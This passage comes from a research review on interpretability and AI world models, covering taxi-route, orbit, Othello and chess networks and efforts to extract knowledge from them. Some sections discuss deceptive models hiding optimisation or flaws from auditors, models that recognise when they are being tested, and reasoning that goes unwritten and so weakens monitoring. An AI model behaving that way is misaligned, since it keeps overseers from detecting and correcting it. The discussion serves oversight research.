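| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

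The network trained on random walks did far better than the others, but it still failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers forced it to take its least likely legal turn 75% of the time, only 51% of its routes were valid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that this network's routes implied. Their algorithm started from the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise follow a route. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have had to pass over other streets. As a control, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

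This control shows that the network's errors were systematic. However, a network with a perfect map would also make systematic errors if it tracked its location incorrectly, so the drawing cannot show whether the map itself is wrong.

### An accurate map inside the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection. They subtracted the overall average from each of these averages to get a direction for each intersection. They then used the intersection averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. At layer 18 of 48, they identified it correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections they tested.

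To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose it is one block west of its destination, so the correct move is east. They subtract the direction for that intersection and add the direction for the one a block north of the destination. If the network uses the edited position, it should now move south. The network made the move that the new position required in 93% of 200 such cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

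To recover the map's streets, the researchers added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the network a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict, from ordinary rides, where each possible move would lead. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were correct for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi did not take.

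The network represents the compass bearing of its goal separately from its street map, using two directions in activation space that Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When the researchers removed these two directions, at least 99.5% of the network's moves were still legal, but its success at reaching goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing two random directions had no such effect. An output test that counted only completed routes would have detected the severe failure but not shown that the street map was intact.

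### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to interference between overlapping features. The network stores 4,516 intersection directions in a small part of its activation space, where 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and θ the angle between its direction and that of a wrong intersection. The reading for the wrong one is w cos θ + n, where n is noise along its direction. The wrong intersection therefore has the stronger reading whenever

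n > w(1 − cos θ).

In mild cases of confusion, cos θ was typically 0.65. An intersection with that value would need noise of 178 to win when w is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in one experiment, but only 60 when w is 171, which is typical of the most serious failures.

Many of these mistakes are harmless because the network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. If it confuses two of them, it still makes a legal turn, and it can then recover its position from the intersections it passed earlier. An illegal turn becomes likely when the signal is so weak that the network mistakes an intersection for a less similar one.

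The signal was weakest in situations that almost never occurred in training. The rides used to draw the map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. After 60 moves, a ride might still be at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

Interventions that caused errors and interventions that reduced them both support this explanation. When the network had located the taxi correctly, weakening the location signal and adding noise produced illegal turns. Among failures in which a related but wrong intersection had the strongest reading, removing the noise cut the probability of illegal turns by 80%, and strengthening the true signal cut it by 56%. When the researchers pushed the network towards a wrong intersection of their choice, up to 48% of its moves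 became illegal at the true intersection, and all of those moves were legal at the chosen one. A random push of the same size made at most 12% of moves illegal.

They then reinforced the true position after every move and repeated the tests.

| Test | Original network | True position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
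| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Reinforcement removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test, a third in the compression test and a quarter in the detour test. This is strong evidence that position errors cause many of the failures, but much of the poor performance on detours may have another cause.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that the compression test does not reliably show whether two routes lead to the same internal position. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the activations gave the correct shared intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. A pair fails if a single turn in any of 30 sampled continuations falls below the 1% threshold, and when the continuations are long, the 30 together can contain about 2,500 turns. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. The test can also be too lenient.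 A network at a very early stage of training scored 0.40, although only 1.8% of its rides were legal, because it made similar errors after both routes.

This makes other compression results harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues had applied the test to language models solving seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle with three people but scored only 0.21 for compression. The low score shows that its answers were inconsistent, but no longer shows that it failed to represent the possible seating plans.

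### What the reanalysis leaves open

The favourable results apply to networks trained on random walks. In the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and their street probes were right for 23.5% and 12.2% of moves. For those networks, the 2024 verdict still looks correct. The network trained on true shortest routes was the best at finding them, so success at a task can be a poor guide to the quality of a network's map.

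The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections. The probes show that the network contains information about where a move leads, but not that it uses this information to choose a route. Steering tests whether the network itself computes the next intersection, but it replaces the taxi's normal history with an average. In a smaller network that the researchers trained, steering results got worse late in training while probe results improved. They therefore treat a good steering result as evidence of a street but a bad one as inconclusive. They also found that the intersections' latitude and longitude were easy to read from the network, but did not show that the network uses them.

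They took the design of that smaller network from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) and also tested two already trained networks from that work. One learned only to predict the next turn, and the other also learned to predict its own next internal state. The added objective raised the street probes' accuracy from 81.9% to 94.8%. Both small networks handled detours better than the large one, although their maps were of similar quality. They confused intersections less often, perhaps partly because they trained on the data six times instead of once.

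The researchers also relied on the real map to sort activations by intersection, decide which moves were legal and reinforce the true position. Someone using a network to explore an unknown city could not run most of these tests. Manhattan also differs from most environments people would want to learn about, because it has a fixed list of states and each move always has the same result.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

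Scientists would often prefer a general law to a map. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns this law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, and its predictions were almost perfect, scoring above 0.9999 where 1 is the maximum.

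The researchers tested how the network learns something new. If it relies on masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples of a quantity that depends on these alone to generalise well. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law of gravitation. In one, the force depended only on the planet's mass. When they gave a comparison model the true state of each system, the same search found Newton's law every time.

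Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) objected in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the additional training had damaged the representation it was meant to test. They repeated the experiment and compared it with a linear probe, which left the network unchanged. The table gives results on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
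|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The sun's mass varied in the original training data but was the same in every retraining example. After retraining, speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that changed most. Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted poorly and the probe's average error was 140%, but retraining the whole network reduced the error to 18% because the network learned the answer during the test.

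The two teams partly answer different questions. A scientist who plans to adapt a network to new tasks needs to know how it generalises after retraining, which Vafa and colleagues measured. That measurement is a poor way to find out what the network contained before retraining. The probe is better for that purpose, but Internò and colleagues did not edit the force represented inside the network to see whether its predicted orbit changed. An average error of 24.5% is also large for an extracted law. Their formula contained the correct 1/r² term, but also a term that does not belong in Newton's law.

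In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the network had been trained. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing. Predictions improved, but with 100 past positions as input, the network still represented orbits as Kepler did, as ellipses. Probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force score rose to 0.999 and the ellipse scores fell to about 0.9.

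The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that has only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something close to a. The simulated sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so the experiment could not show whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. It does show that accurate prediction can favour the less general model, because the networks with the longer history predicted orbits better.

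### Does Othello-GPT have rules or only special cases?

Even a correct representation of the current state may come from a long list of special-case rules. Jennifer Lin and others raised this objection in 2024 about Othello-GPT, a network that represents an Othello board after training only on moves. If B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just placed a disc on A4, one of its neurons marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron has no effect when the same pattern occurs elsewhere on the board. It can also be wrong, because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the error. Hundreds of other neurons each detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. Lin and the others concluded that the network probably relies on many such rules, but they could not rule out that it also uses a more general method.

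The evidence for the board itself still stands. When Li and colleagues changed discs in the network's internal board, the network predicted moves that the new board allowed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to find legal moves, and local rules could carry out both steps. The version trained on random games also did well on the compression and distinction tests of Vafa and colleagues, so a collection of local rules can behave coherently.

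*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) strengthens the case that language models trained on Othello represent the board. It found that seven such models learned similar features of the board's layout. But this similarity does not show how each model works out which discs to flip. The objection that the models rely on special cases therefore matters most to someone who wants to extract the rules of Othello. They would get hundreds of special cases, and if none covered a rare arrangement, tests on typical games might never reveal the gap.

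A related objection is that networks keep only the parts of the state they need for the next move. When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to reproduce the whole Othello board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The Manhattan network also grouped intersections by their legal moves, yet the researchers could still tell nearly all of them apart. So similar representations for two states do not prove that a network has lost the difference between them.

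### Four checks and what each kind of test can miss

An extracted model should include the states that matter, predict the right transitions between them, and describe something the network uses. It should also remain accurate outside the training distribution, the range of situations that were common in training. Output tests and internal tests have different weaknesses in checking each of these requirements.

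| Check | What output tests can miss | What internal tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Differences between states that allow the same next moves | States for which the researcher has no label |
| Correct transitions | Errors that affect behaviour only many moves later | Transitions that depend on more history than the test supplies |
| Causal use | Shortcuts that give the same answers as the model | Readable information that plays no part in the output |
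| Performance outside the training distribution | Whether the map, the position or the choice of move failed | A correct representation that the network fails to activate in unfamiliar situations |

An average can hide the most important gaps in a world model's coverage. The Manhattan reanalysis reports results by intersection, so a rarely visited intersection counts as much as a busy one. The lowest accuracy at any intersection was 77.8%. The street steering test covered 8,934 streets, compared with 9,846 in the original description of the map. Someone planning to use the extracted map would want a list of the streets that were untested or wrong.

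Transition errors also build up along a route. If a map were built from the steering results, and its errors were independent, all ten streets of a ten-street route would be correct only 7% of the time (0.766¹⁰), or 32% of the time with the probes' accuracy. A map can be much less reliable about where a turn leads than about which turns are allowed. For this network, the researchers recovered the exact set of legal moves at 99.4% of intersections.

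An extracted world model may have little effect on what the network does. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and used probes to read the board from each network's last layer. In one attack, they chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, but this often did little to make the networks play illegal moves. When the network trained on the largest set of human games did play illegal moves under this attack, about 80% of them were also illegal on the probe's board, so the network played them even though that board was accurate enough to rule them out.

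Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted have little or no causal role in most of their networks. But they read the boards only at the last layer, and no layer comes after it to use them. The networks might use a board in an earlier layer, as the editing experiments on Othello-GPT suggest. In the Manhattan network, for instance, changing the taxi's position worked best at layer 11, while reading it worked best at layer 18.

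The same study shows that tests outside the training distribution can reveal errors that ordinary tests rarely trigger. The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then played against the networks, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 networks made errors. Against the network trained on the largest set of human games, this attack succeeded in fewer than 40% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. Some of the other networks became unreliable as soon as a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

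An extracted model needs its own version of this test because it may fail in different cases from the network. Someone could copy the Manhattan network's streets into an ordinary route-finding program. The program would always keep track of the taxi's position, so it would avoid the errors caused by interference, but it would still contain every wrong street and follow each one every time.

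## Can what a network has learned be turned into knowledge that people can use?

A street map copied from the Manhattan network would still be useful if the network were deleted. Microscope AI, the proposal that people learn from a network's internals instead of letting it act, applies this idea to advanced AI.

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* explains the idea with Google Translate. The system gives its users translations, whereas a microscope would show them the knowledge of languages that the network needs to produce those translations. A linguist might learn something about grammar that way without translating anything.

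### The safety argument for a microscope

Hubinger describes the proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers first train a network to predict some set of data, and use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimisation (searching through possible actions or plans for the one that best serves a goal). People then study what the network has learned about the data and use that knowledge to make better decisions.

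Developers of a system that acts on its own have to make sure it has learned the right goal, and a deceptive system may hide a wrong one. Developers who use a network as a microscope only have to find out whether it is optimising for anything at all, and stop if it is. The network also takes no actions itself, so an error in what it has learned does harm only if somebody acts on it.

The two steps assume that a network can predict without optimising, which Hubinger considers an open question. A good world model should answer questions such as which action would be best for a particular person in a given situation, and it may need some kind of search to do so. Suppose a network has to predict whether a company's engineers will solve a technical problem before a product launch. The network may predict most accurately by looking for a solution itself. Developers could rule out such questions,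 but people would often want the answers. Developers could instead permit search that only serves a prediction, but their tools would then have to distinguish it from search for ways to influence the world.

The tools would also have to detect optimisation before the network became able to hide it. The auditing games give little reason for confidence, since white-box tools did worst on models strongly trained to deny their flaws. Hubinger also mentions Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation. This argument concerns a theoretical limit that no computer can reach, so it may not apply to real networks.

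### Would people be too slow?

A safe microscope might still be less competitive than systems that act. Hubinger points out that it couldn't control a robot's fine movements or make the many small decisions that don't justify a person's wages. It could compete better on the few large decisions involved in running a company or directing research, where including a person costs little. People could also use what they learn to build safer acting systems. Olah expects acting systems to be more competitive by default, but thinks developers might manage with microscopes for quite some time if the largest group of them had a long lead over the next.

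Reading a network takes time too. Olah thinks that people could in principle translate a whole network into code they understand, but that the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has millions of lines. Few people are qualified to do even a small part of this. Sharkey and colleagues note that most scientists cannot use microscope AI because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

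Cammarata hopes to speed up the work by having AI agents run the experiments that test explanations of neurons and circuits. This could remove much of the delay, but it also changes the safety argument, because the network would then be examined by agents that can act, and people would have to trust their reports.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a way to get knowledge from a network without decoding its internals. Its "Scientist AI" would be trained to explain events and estimate the probability of each explanation, rather than to pursue goals. People would use what it states, so they would depend on its statements being complete and honest.

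Another way is to build the network from human concepts from the start. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple games on a grid. One part of the system learns to turn an image into statements such as "the agent is in this cell" and "that cell is a wall". Written rules then compute the next state. One rule moves the agent one cell to the right if its action is to step right and no wall is in the way. Because people can read the rules, they can also replace them. The researchers could change a door's rule so that it opened and closed at every step, without retraining the part that recognises images.

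But the method assumes that people already fully understand how the environment works. It gives them a model they can inspect and plan with, but they learn nothing new about the rules. Extracting knowledge from a network is most useful where nobody knows the rules yet.

### Equations and programs

The experiments on planetary orbits showed that a network can predict almost perfectly without yielding Newton's law. Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made extraction easier by building the network in the same form as many physical laws. For every pair of objects, one part of the network computes a message

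mᵢⱼ = φ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two objects. The network adds up all the messages that reach an object, and a second part uses the total to predict how the object will move. The total force on a planet is likewise a sum of separate forces from other bodies. The researchers also encouraged the network to use as few numbers as possible in each message.

They then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to each part of the network. Searching each part separately greatly reduces the number of possibilities to try. If two parts each have a million candidate formulas, there are two million formulas to try instead of a trillion combinations. In simulations of particles with known forces, the method recovered the force laws.

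That result confirmed the method but produced no new physics. The team then applied it to a detailed simulation of dark matter and obtained a new formula, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The formula was more accurate than the network it came from on data outside the training range, which is a good sign that it captured something more general than the network's quirks. The test data still came from a simulation, so the formula describes the simulated universe. Only observations could show how well it describes the real one.

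The network's internals made the search feasible by supplying smaller pieces to work with. But the researchers had chosen those pieces when they designed the network. A scientist who did not know that the answer was a sum over pairs would have had more trouble.

Other researchers have extracted programs from networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. These networks read an input one step at a time and keep an internal state between steps. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit needs to remember only whether to carry a one. The method looks for a simple representation like this in the network's state, finds the rule that updates it, and writes the result as a Python program. People can then check the program on new cases without the network.

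The method solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked to write programs. GPT-4 solved 30, so together they solved 43. Programmers could easily solve the tasks, so the programs were not new knowledge. The comparison is also old, and later language models would probably solve most of the tasks that GPT-4 missed. The method is still appealing because it uses no human code, so it does not need anyone to have written a similar program before.

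### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to world champions

People may be able to use some of what a network has learned before anyone can write it down. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

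AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible lines of play. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line and several worse ones. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one. To find a concept, the researchers looked for a direction v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T,

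where T is the length of the line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. (The solution v = 0 would satisfy every inequality, so a working version has to exclude it.) The result is a direction that is more active throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than throughout the plan it rejected. Reversing the inequality gives concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid. No one has to label the positions first.

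Most of these directions were useless for teaching because they fitted only one position or represented something well known. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected positions in which the same inequalities held. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. In the examples they display, this worked much better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of positions brought the early version to a level that ordinary training would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds to reach. This filter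 removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and games between grandmasters through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

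All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts and first tried to solve them unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, or described the concepts to them in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

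| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with the seven that the published figure suggests. This still points to a real improvement, but the 13 concepts are not fully independent because only four people supplied all the results.

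It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster given this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

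Schut and colleagues admit that they cannot easily explain what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. A grandmaster might have learned the concept, or might have learned from AlphaZero to look for strange, patient moves in any puzzle. They raise the second possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The network students had a control group trained on random positions, but the grandmasters did not. To test this, a second group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions chosen without the concept directions. If that group improved just as much, the concepts would have added nothing.

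The same control would show whether interpretability was necessary. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which anyone can get from a chess program, and AlphaZero's internals only determined which puzzles were grouped together. The external confirmation is also limited, because the test measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters won more games. Agreement is a reasonable measure in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but most sciences have no comparable standard.

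The concepts are plausibly new, since the grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural". But the filter shows only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so someone may have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in situations where people would not think of using them.

Teaching people what networks have learned will become harder if stronger networks use stranger concepts. Olah expects a network's concepts to become clearer as it approaches human ability and then increasingly alien beyond it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar within a single chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy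 in early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. However, a failed probe may only mean that the researchers described the right concept in the wrong terms, as the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello showed.

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Biologists have trained networks on data that people can't interpret by eye, so biology is a natural place to try extracting knowledge from networks. Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, learned from the DNA of organisms across all domains of life. Features that sparse autoencoders found in it match known structures, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Biologists could confirm these features against existing maps of genomes. The matches suggest that the model has learned real biology, but biologists already knew about these structures.

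*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a study of Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from human DNA and from methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. A classifier built on its activations detects Alzheimer's disease from the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

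Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Using probes, the team could easily read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer. To find out which mattered, they trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

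The team then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the training group and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. They combined these into a score with a simple statistical formula. For comparison, they did the same with measurements of methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

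The table gives results for 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measurements used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
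| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is the right kind of confirmation, because it used new people and a formula that anyone can read, but the sample is far too small to settle the matter. The interval for fragment length starts just above the score expected from guessing and overlaps heavily with the other two intervals, so the data do not firmly establish that length is the better signal. The formula that combined all three kinds of measurement scored only 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients and controls, which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain disease.

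Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease. Interpreting the model can't resolve this, because a network will use an artefact as readily as a symptom if both predict the diagnosis. Larger studies could resolve it. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

Researchers already used fragment lengths to detect cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. A scientist who had thought of doing so could have computed the same measurements without a network. Researchers could also have discovered the classifier's reliance on length without examining its internals, by changing the lengths in its input and checking whether the diagnosis changed. Examining the internals helped by drawing the team's attention to length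 when they were expecting methylation. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", and it would save money if it reliably ranked good ideas above bad ones. One success cannot show how reliable it is. To measure that, researchers would need to record every hypothesis that such tools suggest and compare the share that hold up with the share for hypotheses that experts choose without the tools.

### Why not ask the model?

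All of these methods take expert work to produce a formula, a set of puzzles or a clue, whereas a language model will write out an answer on request. By late 2026, AI models were producing new mathematical proofs, many of them with code that a computer can check. A mathematician can learn from such a proof without knowing anything about the model's activations, and a proof checker can confirm it even if the model is untrustworthy.

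Agents can also search data for discoveries. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, and that the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports a dispute over the discovery. Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does. Reading the agents' activations probably wouldn't reveal the enzymes' function, since nothing suggests that the agents knew it. Biologists will have to determine it in the laboratory.

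Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people about itself through conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and finds confusing. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then design puzzles for that weakness and answer questions about them, which was not possible for the grandmasters in the real experiment.

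Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to evaluate. Every conversation goes differently, and the person's replies are part of the method, so researchers can't easily repeat a lesson under controlled conditions. A conversation also leaves no fixed result for others to examine, although the model could write a report at the end. Kim and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals may be better when the model might be deceptive, because a conversation can easily miss what the model doesn't bring up.

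For much scientific work, asking the model is likely to be better than reading its internals. Asking takes little effort and no special training, and people can often check the answer on its own merits. Reading the internals is worthwhile only if it provides something that a conversation can't.

Interpretability may be useful for extracting knowledge that a model cannot put into words. Pleiades and AlphaZero, for example, do not produce language. A language model could still study them by varying their inputs and describing the pattern in their outputs, so examining their internals matters most when nobody knows which part of the input to vary. Language models may also be unable to explain skills that they clearly have. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own behaviour but showed no sign of using information from its internals to do so.

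Kim and colleagues describe a method that might connect the two approaches. Researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train that word to stand for a concept that has no exact human name, such as the model's own standard for a good answer. People can then use the word in conversation and ask the model about it. Researchers might one day name a direction like those in the AlphaZero study in the same way, though the model's explanation of the new word could still be wrong.

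Interpretability could also help check a model's statements. Proofs don't need this check, but many useful claims take years to test. Suppose a model recommends a drug and gives the drug's effect on a certain protein as its reason. Before a trial showed whether the drug works, researchers could alter the model's representation of the protein and see whether the recommendation changes. If it did not, the stated reason was probably not the real one. Kim and colleagues suggest combining such interventions with questions, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with the changes researchers were making inside it.

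The Pando experiments on hidden decision rules are a small test of this. Truthful explanations from the model helped the investigator slightly more than the best white-box tool did, but the tool was clearly better when the explanations were misleading. A person trying to learn from a model may not know whether its explanation is truthful.

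## What practical goals should this work be judged against?

The Pando experiments showed that the value of an interpretability tool depends on what people could have done without it. Researchers have often left out this comparison and instead judged tools against one another or by how convincing their explanations looked. Some have since proposed stricter standards, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed their priorities.

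### Competing standards

In 2023, Stephen Casper, who helped run the tests with planted trojans in image classifiers, argued that interpretability research should be judged by whether it produces tools that engineers can use on real problems, and evidence that these tools beat the alternatives. The trojan tests applied this standard, because a tool succeeded only if it helped someone identify a trigger.

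In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a standard for choosing interpretability projects. Over the previous year, they had given up near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main aim. Under this standard, researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI. Most such goals can't be tested yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. They then try the simplest method that might work. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

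The team's main example is the attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. The goal is to learn how future models behave when they don't think they are being tested. The proxy task was to suppress evaluation awareness in one current model, and a steering vector made from a pair of prompts was enough to do that.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, judges research by what it enables people to do. It counts work as actionable if the work guides decisions that serve a purpose outside interpretability and that people would not have made otherwise. It rates work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well evidence supports that action, so a vague remark that the findings might help safety research scores low on both. The right kind of explanation also depends on who will use it. For example, a radiologist needs to know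 whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, which a map of influential pixels may not show.

This standard is broader than Google DeepMind's because it counts better performance as well as safety. Some safety researchers see better performance as a drawback, since the same insights could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Even researchers sympathetic to the standard find it hard to meet. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

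Anthropic's team previously aimed to fully understand how networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways of describing model cognition. One reason for the change is that testers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

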